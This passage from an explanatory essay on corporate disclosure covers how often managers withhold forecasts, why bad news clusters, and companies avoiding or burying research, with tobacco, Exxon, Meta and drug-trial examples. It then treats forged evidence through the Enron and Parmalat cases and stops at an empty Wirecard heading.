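That result depends on investors drawing the right inference. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* models a market in which share prices don't fully reflect what a missing forecast implies. Shares in silent companies are then overpriced, so managers are under less pressure to disclose. If real markets behave this way, a method that assumes correct pricing could wrongly attribute some deliberate silences to frictions.

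### Why the estimates differ

The published figures for withholding range from about 4% to 40%.

| Study | Managers without information, or facing a friction | Withholding by informed managers | Added uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, quarterly guidance | 30% to 46% | 4.3% to 20.7% | no estimate |
| Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic, annual forecasts | 35% | 17% | 3% |
| *The dynamics of concealment*, earnings forecasts | about 50% | about 40% | just under 8% |

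*The dynamics of concealment* (Bertomeu, Marinovic and colleagues, 2022) reports the highest figures. It finds that 80% of companies manage information strategically, that managers know more than outsiders about half the time, and that companies conceal information about 40% of the time. The 40% is probably a share of the periods in which managers have something to conceal, and the table treats it that way. If it were a share of all periods, managers would publish what they know in only one period out of ten, which seems too rare.

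On this reading, companies publish a forecast in about 30% of periods, compared with 54% in the 2020 estimates. The two studies probably differ in which companies they include or what they count as a forecast. In the 2026 random-cost estimate, about a third of companies with average news issue a forecast, which is closer to the lower rate.

The models also explain bad-news forecasts differently. *The dynamics of concealment* uses a model in which managers build reputations over time. Kellogg Insight's *Managing Managers' Reputations* describes an earlier model of this kind, by Anne Beyer and Ronald Dye, in which "forthcoming" managers disclose what they know and "strategic" managers disclose when it benefits them. An unfavorable forecast makes investors think the manager is more likely to be forthcoming, so a strategic manager may publish bad news to earn their trust.

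In a model without reputations, published bad news is a sign that managers withhold little. Once reputations matter, the same forecasts can come either from managers who are honest by habit or from managers who are building trust so they can hide bad news later. Managers could therefore be concealing much more, which may also explain why the studies seem to disagree. Ma and colleagues tested companies individually and rejected strategic reporting for between a third and two thirds of them, whereas *The dynamics of concealment* classes only 20% as non-strategic. A test based on the simpler theory could wrongly reject strategic reporting for a manager who sometimes publishes bad news to protect his reputation.

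Managers may also stay silent persistently when they do have information. Zhou (2017), in *Disclosure Dynamics and Investor Learning*, extends Verrecchia's fixed-cost model to investors who learn only gradually how profitable the company is. A manager has more reason to publish when investors are too pessimistic. Because investors' beliefs change slowly, the same companies keep publishing or staying silent.

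Zhou fitted this model to companies with at least five consecutive years of data between 2003 and 2014, 57% of which issued a forecast every year. In a regression of each year's decision to forecast on the previous year's, the coefficient was 0.64 in the real data and 0.63 in the model. The published version of *Disclosure Dynamics and Investor Learning* calculates that this persistence would fall by 17% to 27% if investors already knew how profitable each company was. Investor learning therefore explains part of the persistence, and a method that attributes all of it to managers remaining uninformed will overstate how often they are uninformed.

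Until researchers can observe what managers knew, none of these percentages deserves much confidence. Most silences are probably not deliberate concealment, but such concealment seems common enough to be worth looking for.

### The case that managers hoard bad news

Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, looked at share prices instead of patterns of silence. Suppose managers let good news leak out quickly but withhold bad news as long as they can. If good news worth $10 a share has already raised the price by $6 before the announcement, the announcement adds only $4. Bad news of the same size that nobody outside the company has heard lowers the price by the full $10 when it is announced. Withholding should therefore make the market react more strongly to announcements of bad news than of good news. They found this pattern and concluded that managers, on average,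 delay bad news.

Prices may react more to bad news because it is bigger or more believable, rather than because managers withheld it. The tests use changes in dividends and management forecasts, according to *The Effect of News*, a review of the article. Companies tend to raise dividends in small steps and cut them only when they are in serious trouble, so a cut can contain more news than an increase even if managers announce both at once. Investors may also believe a manager's bad forecast more readily than a good one, because managers have less reason to invent bad news. But *Managers' Forecasts of Long-Term Growth in Earnings* finds that analysts, but not investors, seem to understand that unfavorable growth forecasts are more informative. If investors also miss this in short-term forecasts, credibility explains less of the difference in price reactions.

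Research on stock-price crashes starts from the idea that managers who keep withholding bad news eventually have to release a lot of it at once, and the price collapses. Researchers typically define a crash as a week in which a company's return, adjusted for market movements, falls about three standard deviations below its average. They then test whether crashes are more common where managers can hide more, for example because the accounts are hard to interpret. It is hard to separate withheld news from ordinary risk this way. A factory fire can cause a crash even if nobody concealed anything, and companies with obscure accounts may also be in riskier businesses. The evidence of withholding is stronger when an investigator can show that the information behind the fall was months old.

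Short sellers have a reason to look for bad news that managers haven't published, so their positions can help estimate it. *Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?* (2019) uses residual short interest, the part of short sellers' positions that a company's ordinary characteristics don't explain, as a measure of managers' private bad news. Companies with more private bad news by this measure disclosed less of it in their guidance and in Form 8-K filings, the reports US public companies file soon after major events. This pattern was weaker where companies faced a higher risk of lawsuits and stronger where managers had more reason to support the share price.

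Causation could also run the other way. Once a manager publishes bad news, the price falls and short sellers have less reason to keep their positions. Large short positions would then remain mainly at companies that have said nothing, even if most managers with bad news disclose it promptly. The results for lawsuits and price incentives give some support to the view that managers withhold bad news deliberately, because we would expect those results if managers were weighing the risks and benefits of silence.

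Pay may be one of those incentives. *Managers Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures* points out that stock-based pay may fail to align managers with shareholders if the shares vest, or become sellable, soon. A manager whose shares vest next month gains from delaying bad news by six weeks, while one who has to hold them for five years gains very little.

Managers with good reputations can still withhold bad news. Startupbusiness' *The paradox of transparency* describes a 2026 analysis by Mukherjee, Wang and Okur, who report that the most credible managers have more freedom to decide when to release negative information, and that even high performers tend to delay it. The analysis concerns losses and write-downs, which a company has to recognize at some point, so its findings may not apply to optional forecasts. But the suggested reason, that investors ask fewer questions of managers they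 trust, could apply to forecasts too.

### Why managers sometimes give early warning

Lawsuits are the main reason for a manager to publish bad news before he has to. Douglas Skinner argued in 1994 that early disclosure lowers the chance of a suit, because shareholders can less easily claim that managers failed to inform them promptly. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, add that early disclosure shortens the time in which people buy shares at a misleading price, which reduces the damages they can recover and makes a suit less attractive. Releasing bad news in pieces may also help, since large one-day price falls often set off class actions.

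If managers always disclosed bad news by a certain date, investors would take silence on that date as proof that nothing was wrong, and the share price would jump. But a company with bad news could get the same jump by saying nothing, so investors could not reasonably expect complete honesty.

Marinovic and Varas resolve the puzzle by letting managers disclose at random. In their model, a company is either healthy, with value 1, or impaired, with value 0, and the manager's pay follows the share price. The manager can announce impairment for free, but proving good health is costly. Outsiders may discover an impairment on their own, and a manager who hid it then faces an expected penalty.

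Suppose impairment is permanent. Each year, a healthy company has a 10% chance of becoming impaired, and an impaired company has a 10% chance of being exposed. Exposure costs a manager who concealed the impairment six years' pay at the healthy price, so his expected annual cost of hiding it is 60% of a year's pay at that price. The longer a company stays silent, the more investors worry about hidden damage, and the price drifts down. While the price is above 60% of its healthy level, the manager of an impaired company gains by hiding the impairment. At 60%, he gains nothing by hiding it and begins to disclose at random.

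The rate at which he does so has to hold the price steady. With impairment rate λ, exposure rate μ and disclosure rate h, the price p of a silent company stays constant when

(μ + h)(1 − p) = λ.

With the figures above, μ + h is 0.25, so impaired companies disclose at a rate of 15% a year. Each further month of silence is now partly good news, because an impaired company might have disclosed in that time. This exactly offsets the risk that a healthy company has become impaired, so the price stays at 0.6 until someone reveals the bad news.

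Silence is good news here only in that it stops the price from falling. At 0.6, four in ten silent companies are still impaired, so a steady price at a quiet company in a litigious industry doesn't show that the company is healthy.

The threat of lawsuits also reduces the disclosure of good news. When silence already supports the share price, managers of healthy companies have less reason to pay for proof that their company is doing well. Marinovic and Varas find that they do so only when the company is severely undervalued. A company's failure to answer moderate doubts is therefore weaker evidence of bad news when the threat of lawsuits is high.

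Exposure by outsiders can support a silent company's price even without any penalty. If impairment occurs at a rate of 10% a year and exposure at 50%, the same equation with h at zero gives a price of 0.8, where the drift stops. Silence is therefore more reassuring in a rumor-prone industry, which also makes successful concealment more rewarding. Ebert, Schäfer and Schneider (2022) show that a small increase in the likelihood of leaks leads managers to disclose less when leaks are rare and more when they are already probable. Managers who focus on short-term prices and can't respond to a leak in time are especially willing to disclose first.

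Marinovic and Varas extend their model with a whistle-blower who can investigate at a cost and collects a reward if he finds concealment. He concentrates on companies that have performed poorly and been silent for a long time. Some concealment remains however large the penalty, because the whistle-blower would stop investigating if no company concealed anything.

Early warnings are hard to evaluate from lawsuit records. Jennifer Francis, Donna Philbrick and Katherine Schipper suggested in 1994 that disclosure triggers lawsuits. In Marinovic and Varas's model, disclosure and lawsuits occur together without either causing the other. The companies with the worst news have the most reason to warn investors and are also the most likely to be sued, so simply comparing companies that warned with those that didn't will make warnings look harmful even if they help.

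The two cases are more compatible than they seem. A warning issued three weeks before the earnings report is early relative to the report, but it may be late relative to when the manager learned of the problem. The short-interest results fit both cases, since managers there seem to withhold bad news in general, but less so when a lawsuit is likely. An investor can therefore learn more from a company's exposure to lawsuits than from any average across all companies.

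### Why bad news comes in clusters

Companies in the same industry often publish bad news within days of each other. Viral Acharya, Peter DeMarzo and Ilan Kremer offered an explanation in 2011, which Marinovic and Varas summarize. A manager may have information, which he can disclose now or hold until there is public news about the industry. Waiting is valuable because he can still disclose afterwards.

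We can see this by extending the earlier example, in which company values lie between 0 and 100 and silent companies sell for 33.3. Suppose a manager knows his company is worth 35. An industry report due next week has an even chance of raising the silence price to 50 or lowering it to 16.7. If he discloses today, the company sells for 35 either way. If he waits, it sells for 50 after a good report, and after a bad one he can still disclose and get 35. Waiting gets him 42.5 on average, so he waits, even though today's silence price undervalues his company.

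A bad report has the effect that Jung and Kwon described, but on many companies at once, so their announcements cluster. Many of the figures they publish would have been bad news a month earlier.

Ewa Sletten reported evidence for this in 2012. She argued that a fall in the share price prompts managers to issue forecasts they had withheld as bad news, because the same forecasts are good news relative to the lower price. When the managers first had the information also matters. If a company reveals in June, just after a rival's warning, that it lost its largest customer in March, the rival's warning explains why the company spoke in June but not why it had stayed silent until then.

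Announcements of bad news may also cluster around dates that managers can foresee. Marinovic and Varas predict that when an asset has a fixed life, such as a drug under patent, companies will delay announcing setbacks until shortly before that life ends. They knew of no test of this prediction.

### Telling hoarding from ignorance

The sign of withheld bad news that the models support most strongly is a company stopping its regular guidance, but companies also stop as a matter of policy. On December 13, 2002, Coca-Cola announced that it would no longer give quarterly earnings guidance, saying it wanted investors to focus on long-run performance, and AT&T and McDonald's soon made similar announcements. An investor can check whether a company announced the change in advance, whether it also stayed quiet in good quarters, and how profits turned out in the first period without a forecast. A company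 that stops before a poor year and resumes before a good one probably has not changed its policy.

It also helps to look at what investors believed when the forecasts stopped. In Zhou's model, managers are less likely to publish when investors are too optimistic about profits. If forecasts stop after a long rise in the share price, managers may be unable to confirm what the market expects, even if the company isn't in trouble.

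Disclosures by competitors show what a manager could have known. If four of five airlines publish forecasts based on the same fuel prices and similar bookings, it's hard to believe that the fifth has no forecast. Its silence is stronger evidence of withheld bad news after bad news about the industry, because an unaffected company would have an unusually strong reason to prove that it was unaffected. Competitors' disclosures reveal little about risks that affect only one company, such as a failed product trial or a dispute with a single customer.

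Insider trades are evidence of what managers believed. In the United States, directors and senior officers have to report most trades in their own company's shares within two business days. If several of them sell during a silence and the company then announces bad news, they probably knew more than they had disclosed. Managers also sell to pay taxes or spread their risk, often under plans they set up long before, so an investor should compare the sales with each person's usual pattern. If managers don't sell, that proves little, because the law forbids them to trade on important information they haven't disclosed.

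A pending lawsuit can reveal what a company knew and when. Complaints sometimes quote internal documents or former employees, and these quotations can show that a forecast existed while the company was silent. Until a court has examined them, they are the plaintiffs' selection of the evidence. A suit also gives managers a new reason to say nothing, since their lawyers may advise against any statement about the disputed subject. Silence is therefore more useful as evidence if it began before the suit.

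An outsider can combine such signs with the estimated frequency of withholding. If the chance that a silent manager has information starts at 24%, a sign that is three times as common among companies that are withholding as among other silent companies raises it to about 49%. A second sign of the same strength raises it to about 74% if the two are independent. Often they aren't, because a fall in profits can lead a company to stop forecasting and its shareholders to sue. Counting both signs at full strength would then count the same evidence twice.

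## Checking whether a company avoided or buried its own research

Companies often decide whether to find something out, but the estimates of withholding assume that a manager's ignorance is outside his control. A company worried about a product can skip a study that might go badly, or run the study and withhold the result. In either case, the company looks to outsiders as if it has nothing to report.

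### When a test is worth paying for

Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0, and neither the company nor its buyers know which. A test would reveal its value.

If the law requires the company to publish whatever it finds, the company gains nothing on average from testing. A tested product sells for 100 half the time and for 0 the other half, an average of 50, which is also the price of an untested product. The company will therefore skip the test if it costs anything at all.

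Now suppose the company may keep the result to itself and buyers can't see whether it ran a test. If buyers expect no company to test, they pay 50 for a silent company's product. A company that tests in secret can disclose a good result and sell its product for 100, or hide a bad one and still get 50. It gets 75 on average, which is 25 more than it would get without the test.

As more companies test, a larger share of the silent ones are hiding a bad result, so the price of a silent company falls. The formula in Georgiadis's lecture notes, *Module 13*, gives these figures for the example.

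| Companies that test | Silence price | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 25 |
| Half | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| All | 0 | 50 |

A test that costs less than 25 is therefore worth running whatever other companies do. Once all companies run it, buyers take silence to mean 0, so every result is in effect public. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, call this outcome paradoxical because a seller fails to test and disclose only when disclosure is mandatory.

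Companies don't profit from the freedom to stay silent. If the test costs 10, they all run it and keep 40 on average, whereas they would keep 50 under a rule requiring them to publish their results. No company can stop testing on its own, because buyers would take its silence for a bad result.

If buyers know that a company ran the test, its silence can only mean a bad result, so the company again averages 50 and has no reason to pay for the test. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find the same when a test may also produce no usable result: sellers pay for a test if they can run it in secret, but not if their choice of test is public. So when an outsider learns from a supplier or a conference program that a particular study took place, its missing result is much stronger evidence of a bad one, provided the study was likely to produce a result.

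A company may avoid tests even where no law makes it publish them, because a court can later make it hand over its files. Suppose buyers expect no tests, and a bad result has an even chance of surfacing in a lawsuit that costs the company 100. Half of all tests go badly, so the expected loss is 25, which cancels the expected gain of 25 from testing in secret. That gain falls to 5 if the company thinks its product has only a 10% chance of being good. Companies that already expect to fail a cheap test are therefore the most likely to turn it down.

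A company can also choose a test that is too crude to find the problem. In the earlier example, values ranged from 0 to 100, a quarter of companies had no information, and silent companies sold for 33.3. Suppose that quarter ran a test that produced no result. A pass/fail test with a pass mark of 33.3 then earns a company as much on average as a precise measurement, because the company would hide any result below 33.3 either way. If the pass/fail test is cheaper, the company chooses it, and buyers learn only that a product passed. DeMarzo and colleagues show that sellers choose pass marks lower than the most informative ones, and that a regulator can improve on this by raising them.

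*Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) shows that a company can influence its audience by choosing what to learn, even if it reveals everything it finds. Suppose a hospital buys a device only if it is at least 80% likely to be safe, and half of all devices are safe. With a perfectly accurate test, the manufacturer sells half its devices. With a test that passes every safe device and a quarter of the unsafe ones, it sells 62.5% of them, and exactly 80% of those are safe. The manufacturer has disclosed every result but avoided learning which of the devices it sold are unsafe.

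### Who pays for the harm

In the first example, a rule requiring the company to publish its test results stops all testing, because the company has no other use for them. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, study a company that can use the results to set its price, so testing keeps some value even if the company must publish them.

Suppose customers value a product at anything from 0 to 100, the product costs nothing to make, and the expected harm to each customer is equally likely to be 0 or 40. The company earns 25 per potential customer if everyone knows the harm is 0, 9 if everyone knows it is 40, and 16 if nobody knows. If the company tests the product and always publishes the result, it earns 17 on average, 1 more than if nobody knows. If it can hide a bad result, testing raises its average earnings by between 4.5 and 8, depending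 on how many companies buyers think have tested their products.

Full information about the harm is worth 1.5 per potential customer to the company and its customers together. A test that costs 1.2 is worth running, but companies run it only if they are free to hide the result. Companies with that freedom also run a test that costs 3, which is more than the information is worth. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either allowing companies to hide results or forbidding it can be the better rule, and they could not find a simple condition for when each is better.

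Whether disclosure should be mandatory also depends on who investigates. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that voluntary disclosure encourages too much investigation, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers. Buyers may need to be allowed to stay silent, because otherwise they would not look for socially useful information at all. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that mandatory disclosure for sellers no longer gives the best outcome if they already know more than buyers before they investigate, as they often do.

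Legal liability changes a company's incentive to study and disclose a product's risks only if the company has to pay for the harm. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took too little care in making the product, so it takes enough care to avoid paying. Customers bear the remaining harm, and the company has the same reasons as before to hide the risk. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. Customers then don't need to know the risk to decide whether to buy, and the company wants to know it so that it can set the right price. If customers can also reduce the harm by using the product carefully, the company may even want to publish bad results. A missing safety study is therefore more suspicious when customers would bear the harm, or when the harm would appear too late for anyone to trace it to the product.

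### The tobacco companies

In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research for the company and concluded that clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In January 1954 the leading cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, saying they believed their products were not injurious to health and promising to pay for research. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that nicotine is addictive. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

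The companies also ended research that might have added to the evidence. R.J. Reynolds closed its animal laboratory in 1970 and dismissed 26 researchers. At Philip Morris, Victor DeNoble found in the early 1980s that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. The company made him withdraw a paper on the finding from a scientific journal in 1983 and closed his laboratory the next year.

Most of this came out because a paralegal, Merrell Williams, copied Brown & Williamson's files, which reached newspapers and researchers in 1994, and because Minnesota's lawsuit forced the industry to hand over millions of pages before the case settled in 1998. The companies denied fraud, but in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in the US government's racketeering case that they had deceived the public for decades. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009.

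Competition did not lead cigarette companies to disclose how harmful their brands were, although some may have been less harmful than others. Dranove and Jin (2010), drawing on Milgrom and Roberts, explain in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* that a company that proved its brand less harmful would also have told smokers how harmful cigarettes are in general, which would have reduced demand for all of them.

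### Exxon's climate projections

In July 1977 James Black, a senior Exxon scientist, told the company's top managers that scientists generally agreed that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way people were changing the climate. Exxon then equipped a tanker to measure carbon dioxide and built climate models. A 1982 internal report projected future warming and was marked not for distribution outside the company. In public, Exxon called the science unsettled in newspaper advertisements, and its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing in 1997 that the earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. InsideClimate News and the Los Angeles Times published the internal documents in 2015.

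Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared every global warming projection they could find from ExxonMobil's scientists between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, and the projections were at least as good as those of independent scientists at the time. ExxonMobil therefore can't explain its public doubts by claiming that its own models were worse.

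But Exxon's scientists published much of this work in journals under their own names, so the documents are weaker evidence of concealment than the tobacco files. They are stronger evidence that the company told the public something different from what its scientists had found. ExxonMobil replies that people who say "Exxon knew" have reached the wrong conclusions. In 2019 it won a securities fraud case brought by New York's attorney general, but that case was about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules.

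### Meta's research on young users

In 2019 and 2020, researchers at Facebook, now Meta, surveyed teenagers about Instagram. According to one of their slides, 32% of teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. In March 2021, Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that research he had seen found that social apps can have mental health benefits. That September, the Wall Street Journal published the slides, which former employee Frances Haugen had copied.

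Meta replied that some of the studies covered only a few dozen teenagers, and that on 11 of 12 problems, such as loneliness and anxiety, more struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The slides record what teenagers believed, which is weak evidence of what Instagram caused. The slides are better evidence that Meta had unfavorable findings and did not mention them.

US school districts made a more serious allegation in a filing that Reuters reported in November 2025. They say Meta ran a study in 2020, called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and that Meta then ended the work without publishing it. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. This explanation is plausible, because the participants knew they had given up Facebook and that could have affected their answers.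 It would be more convincing if Meta had repeated the study with a better method.

Juries began to decide such cases in 2026. On March 25, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, had known the design was dangerous and had failed to warn users (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman who had used both platforms since childhood. *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $3 million* (KIOS, 2026) reports that jurors saw an internal Meta document about bringing teenagers in "as tweens" and another showing that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Zuckerberg testified that the safety of young users had always been a priority.

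The jury in this civil case awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the punitive damages was $2.1 million, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). Google said it would appeal, and Meta did so in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

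The jury's findings were about design, knowledge and warnings, so the verdict doesn't establish that Meta buried research. James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, accused the companies of doing so after the trial. The day before the verdict, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety and failing to protect young users from predators. That case is closer to the question of what Meta told the public. Meta has since lost a much larger case in the same state, but it concerned privacy. Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers* (2026) puts the sum at $25 billion.

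### Counting the trials that nobody published

These three cases depend on documents that happened to become public, so they can't show how often companies bury research. Researchers can count buried drug trials because a company that wants a drug approved in the United States has to give its trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agency's files can serve as a list of what exists. Whether companies keep facts from the agency is a separate problem.

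In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the trial results published in medical journals.

| FDA's judgment of the result | Trials | Published in line with that judgment | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
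| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The FDA considered 51% of 74 antidepressant trials positive. A doctor who read the journals would have found only 51 of those trials, 94% of them apparently positive. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues could not tell how many of the missing papers the companies had held back and how many the journals had rejected. Journals can't explain the whole pattern, though, because they did not choose which results to emphasize in the 11 papers that presented negative or questionable trials as positive.

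Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials unless the sponsors registered them in a public database at the start. A 2007 US law required companies to register many trials and post the results, good or bad, and the FDA's Final Rule of 2017 tightened the requirement. Registration makes it harder to bury a trial because outsiders can see that it took place.

The gap has narrowed since then. When Turner and colleagues repeated their comparison in 2022 for four newer antidepressants, 7 of 15 negative trials had appeared in journals as negative, compared with 3 of 36 in their earlier study. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, examines Phase 2 trials, the mid-stage tests of whether a drug works. After the 2017 rule, the share with results reported within 24 months rose from 60% to 75% for unsuccessful trials and from 85% to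 92% for successful ones, which narrowed the difference from 25 percentage points to 17.

In a broader sample of more than 147,000 Phase 2 and 3 trials, Jennifer Kao found that only 30% reported results within two years, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Companies reported about 25% less often than public sponsors. Her sample probably includes many trials that the law did not cover.

The theory predicts that companies forced to publish will test less, and drug companies did slow down. *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) finds that after the 2007 law companies became about 5% more likely to suspend a drug project and started fewer new ones. The change was larger for diseases in which companies ran most of the trials, where the law revealed the most. Cunningham and colleagues find that the median Phase 2 trial took about 900 days after the 2017 rule,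 up from 700.

Both studies attribute most of this to companies learning from each other. A company drops a project after reading that a rival's similar one failed, and waits if it expects a rival's results soon. Cunningham and colleagues find that companies were less likely to start a trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported results, but only from 2017 on. Neither study is a good test of deliberate ignorance, because a company can't get a drug approved without trials. The theory applies better to optional research, such as further studies of side effects once a drug is on sale. Dranove and Jin suggest a company might limit such studies if it had to disclose every finding.

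### Traces that avoidance leaves

A canceled study is most suspicious if the company stopped it after seeing early results and never replaced it. An outsider can look for the study in trial registers, conference programs, contractors' records and old budgets, and check whether the first results arrived before it was canceled. If the company blames a budget cut, that cut should have stopped other research too. Exxon ended its tanker measurements in 1982, when falling oil prices led it to cut research generally, so that decision alone is weak evidence that Exxon was avoiding or burying the results.

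Lawyers normally review what a company publishes. If they also decide which questions its researchers may ask or what they may write down, that is stronger evidence that the company is avoiding or burying research. In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that lawyers had blocked or altered research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta called the claims nonsense and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since 2022. That number doesn't show whether lawyers kept researchers from asking certain questions. An auditor could compare the proposals researchers submitted with the studies the company approved to see which topics were dropped.

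Staff departures can suggest that a company avoided or buried research when a whole team leaves or is taken off its subject. When R.J. Reynolds dismissed 26 staff in 1970, anyone who followed the field would have been able to see it. Today an outsider can check whether a company's scientists have stopped publishing on a topic or whether the company has stopped hiring for that topic. Former employees may have grievances, so documents from the time are better evidence than what they remember.

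It may be most useful to look for tests that similar companies run and this one doesn't. Like competitors' forecasts, these tests show what the company could have known, and they make it hard to argue that testing is impractical or too expensive. But the company may be waiting for the others' results, as drug companies seem to do. That is reasonable if they all use the same material, since one test is then enough, but competitors' tests can't show whether a product made with the company's own formula is safe.

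## Checking whether the evidence is genuine

The unraveling argument assumes that companies can't forge their evidence. In practice some do, at a cost, and economists call this costly falsification.

### What a document proves

Forging a document is profitable when the gain exceeds the cost of making it plus the expected penalty, which is the penalty times the chance of getting caught.

Suppose half of all companies are worth 100 and the other half are worth 0. A company worth 100 can show investors a letter in which a bank confirms its cash. A worthless company can forge this letter for 5, with a 25% chance of getting caught and paying a penalty of 220, so forgery costs it 60 on average. If investors paid 100 for any company with a letter, every worthless company would forge one. But if they all did, a company with a letter would sell for only 50, which is less than forgery costs. In equilibrium,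 two thirds of the worthless companies forge, so three in five letters are genuine and a company with a letter sells for 60, the same as the average cost of forgery.

How much the letter proves therefore depends on what it costs to forge. If forging costs 100 or more, no company does it and the letter is full proof. If it costs 50 or less, every company has a letter, so having one proves nothing.

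The penalty deters only people who have something left to lose. A company that will run out of money next month may risk a forgery that a healthy company would not. A manager who forged last year's letter already risks prison. Forging another adds little to that risk, while an honest answer this year would expose him. Once a company has started forging, it will probably continue until someone stops it or it runs out of money.

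### How other information affects forgery and disclosure

Better information from other sources makes forgery less attractive, but it can also make honest companies disclose less. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, derive both effects from one result about beliefs. If a person knows more than his audience, he expects new, independent information to move their beliefs, on average, towards his own. A forger knows that his documents overstate his company's value, so he expects such information to bring the price back down. If a company has good news that is expensive to disclose and stays silent, investors undervalue it, but the company expects outside information to raise the price without its paying to disclose.

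Suppose that in the earlier examples, after a company decides what to show, a newspaper has an even chance of finding out and publishing the company's true value. A worthless company now gains at most 50 on average from forging a bank letter. Forgery costs 60, so no company forges.

In the example where disclosure costs 10, companies worth less than 20 stayed silent. With the newspaper, the disclosure threshold rises to 40, because a company can save the 10 and hope that the newspaper reports its value. The newspaper reports the values of half the silent companies, which leaves 20 companies in 100 with unknown values, the same number as before. But those values now range from 0 to 40 instead of 0 to 20, so investors know less than they did without the newspaper.

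Kartik and colleagues find that an audience can be worse off in this way only when disclosure is costly. If disclosure is free, better outside information doesn't change the threshold. If concealment costs money instead, better outside information leads companies to disclose more. Their example of such a cost is the $70 million fine that US regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for not reporting hundreds of death and injury claims. These results assume that the company gains in proportion to how favorably the audience judges it, and that the outside information is independent of the company's own evidence.

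### Enron's hidden guarantees

Enron, a Texas energy company, deceived investors mainly by concealing documents rather than forging them. It moved assets and debts into partnerships that it treated as independent. US accounting rules at the time let a company leave such a partnership off its balance sheet if outside investors contributed equity worth at least 3% of the partnership's assets and really had that money at risk.

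Chewco, a partnership Enron set up in 1997, failed this test. Barclays supplied $11.4 million that Enron counted as outside equity, but a side agreement gave the bank $6.6 million in cash as collateral, which meant much of the money was never at risk. Enron's published accounts were false because they left out Chewco's debts. The side agreement was a genuine contract that would have shown this, but outsiders didn't see it.

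Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, was supposed to check whether the partnerships were independent. Andersen's chief executive told Congress in December 2001 that Enron had not shown the firm the side agreement. Andersen also had a reason not to press Enron too hard, since it earned $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, later testified that he and the chief accountant had kept a secret list of promises that his partnerships would not lose money on certain deals with Enron.

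The fraud came out after Enron's share price fell. Enron had backed some of its off-balance-sheet entities with its own shares, so after the fall those entities could no longer cover the losses it had moved into them. In October 2001 it announced a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity. Journalists and the SEC started asking about the partnerships, and lawyers working for Enron's directors found the Chewco papers. Enron corrected more than four years of accounts in November and filed for bankruptcy on December 2.

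Checking the documents for forgery would not have exposed Chewco, because the ones Andersen saw could all have been real. Andersen could instead have asked Barclays whether it held any collateral or had any other agreement connected with the partnership.

### Parmalat's bank letter

Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, forged evidence of its cash. Bonlat, its subsidiary in the Cayman Islands, claimed to have €3.95 billion at Bank of America. Grant Thornton's Italian affiliate audited Bonlat and wrote to the bank to confirm the balance. The auditor received a letter on the bank's letterhead, dated March 6, 2003, saying that the money was there. Someone at Parmalat had made the letter with a scanner and reportedly put it through a fax machine several times to make it look authentic.

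The auditors had asked the right question, but press accounts at the time said they sent it through Parmalat's own mail service, which allowed Parmalat to intercept the request and answer it. Deloitte, the group's main auditor, relied on Grant Thornton's work for Bonlat. Prosecutors accused two Grant Thornton partners of helping with the fraud, so the check may have been undermined deliberately rather than through carelessness.

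Parmalat's lack of cash exposed its fraud. In December 2003 it failed to repay a €150 million bond on time, although it supposedly had billions in an account at Bank of America. On December 19, the bank said that the account did not exist. Analysts at Merrill Lynch had asked a year earlier why a company with so much cash kept borrowing. Any investor could have asked the same question, because the published financial statements showed both the reported cash and the debt.

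### Wirecard's escrow accounts

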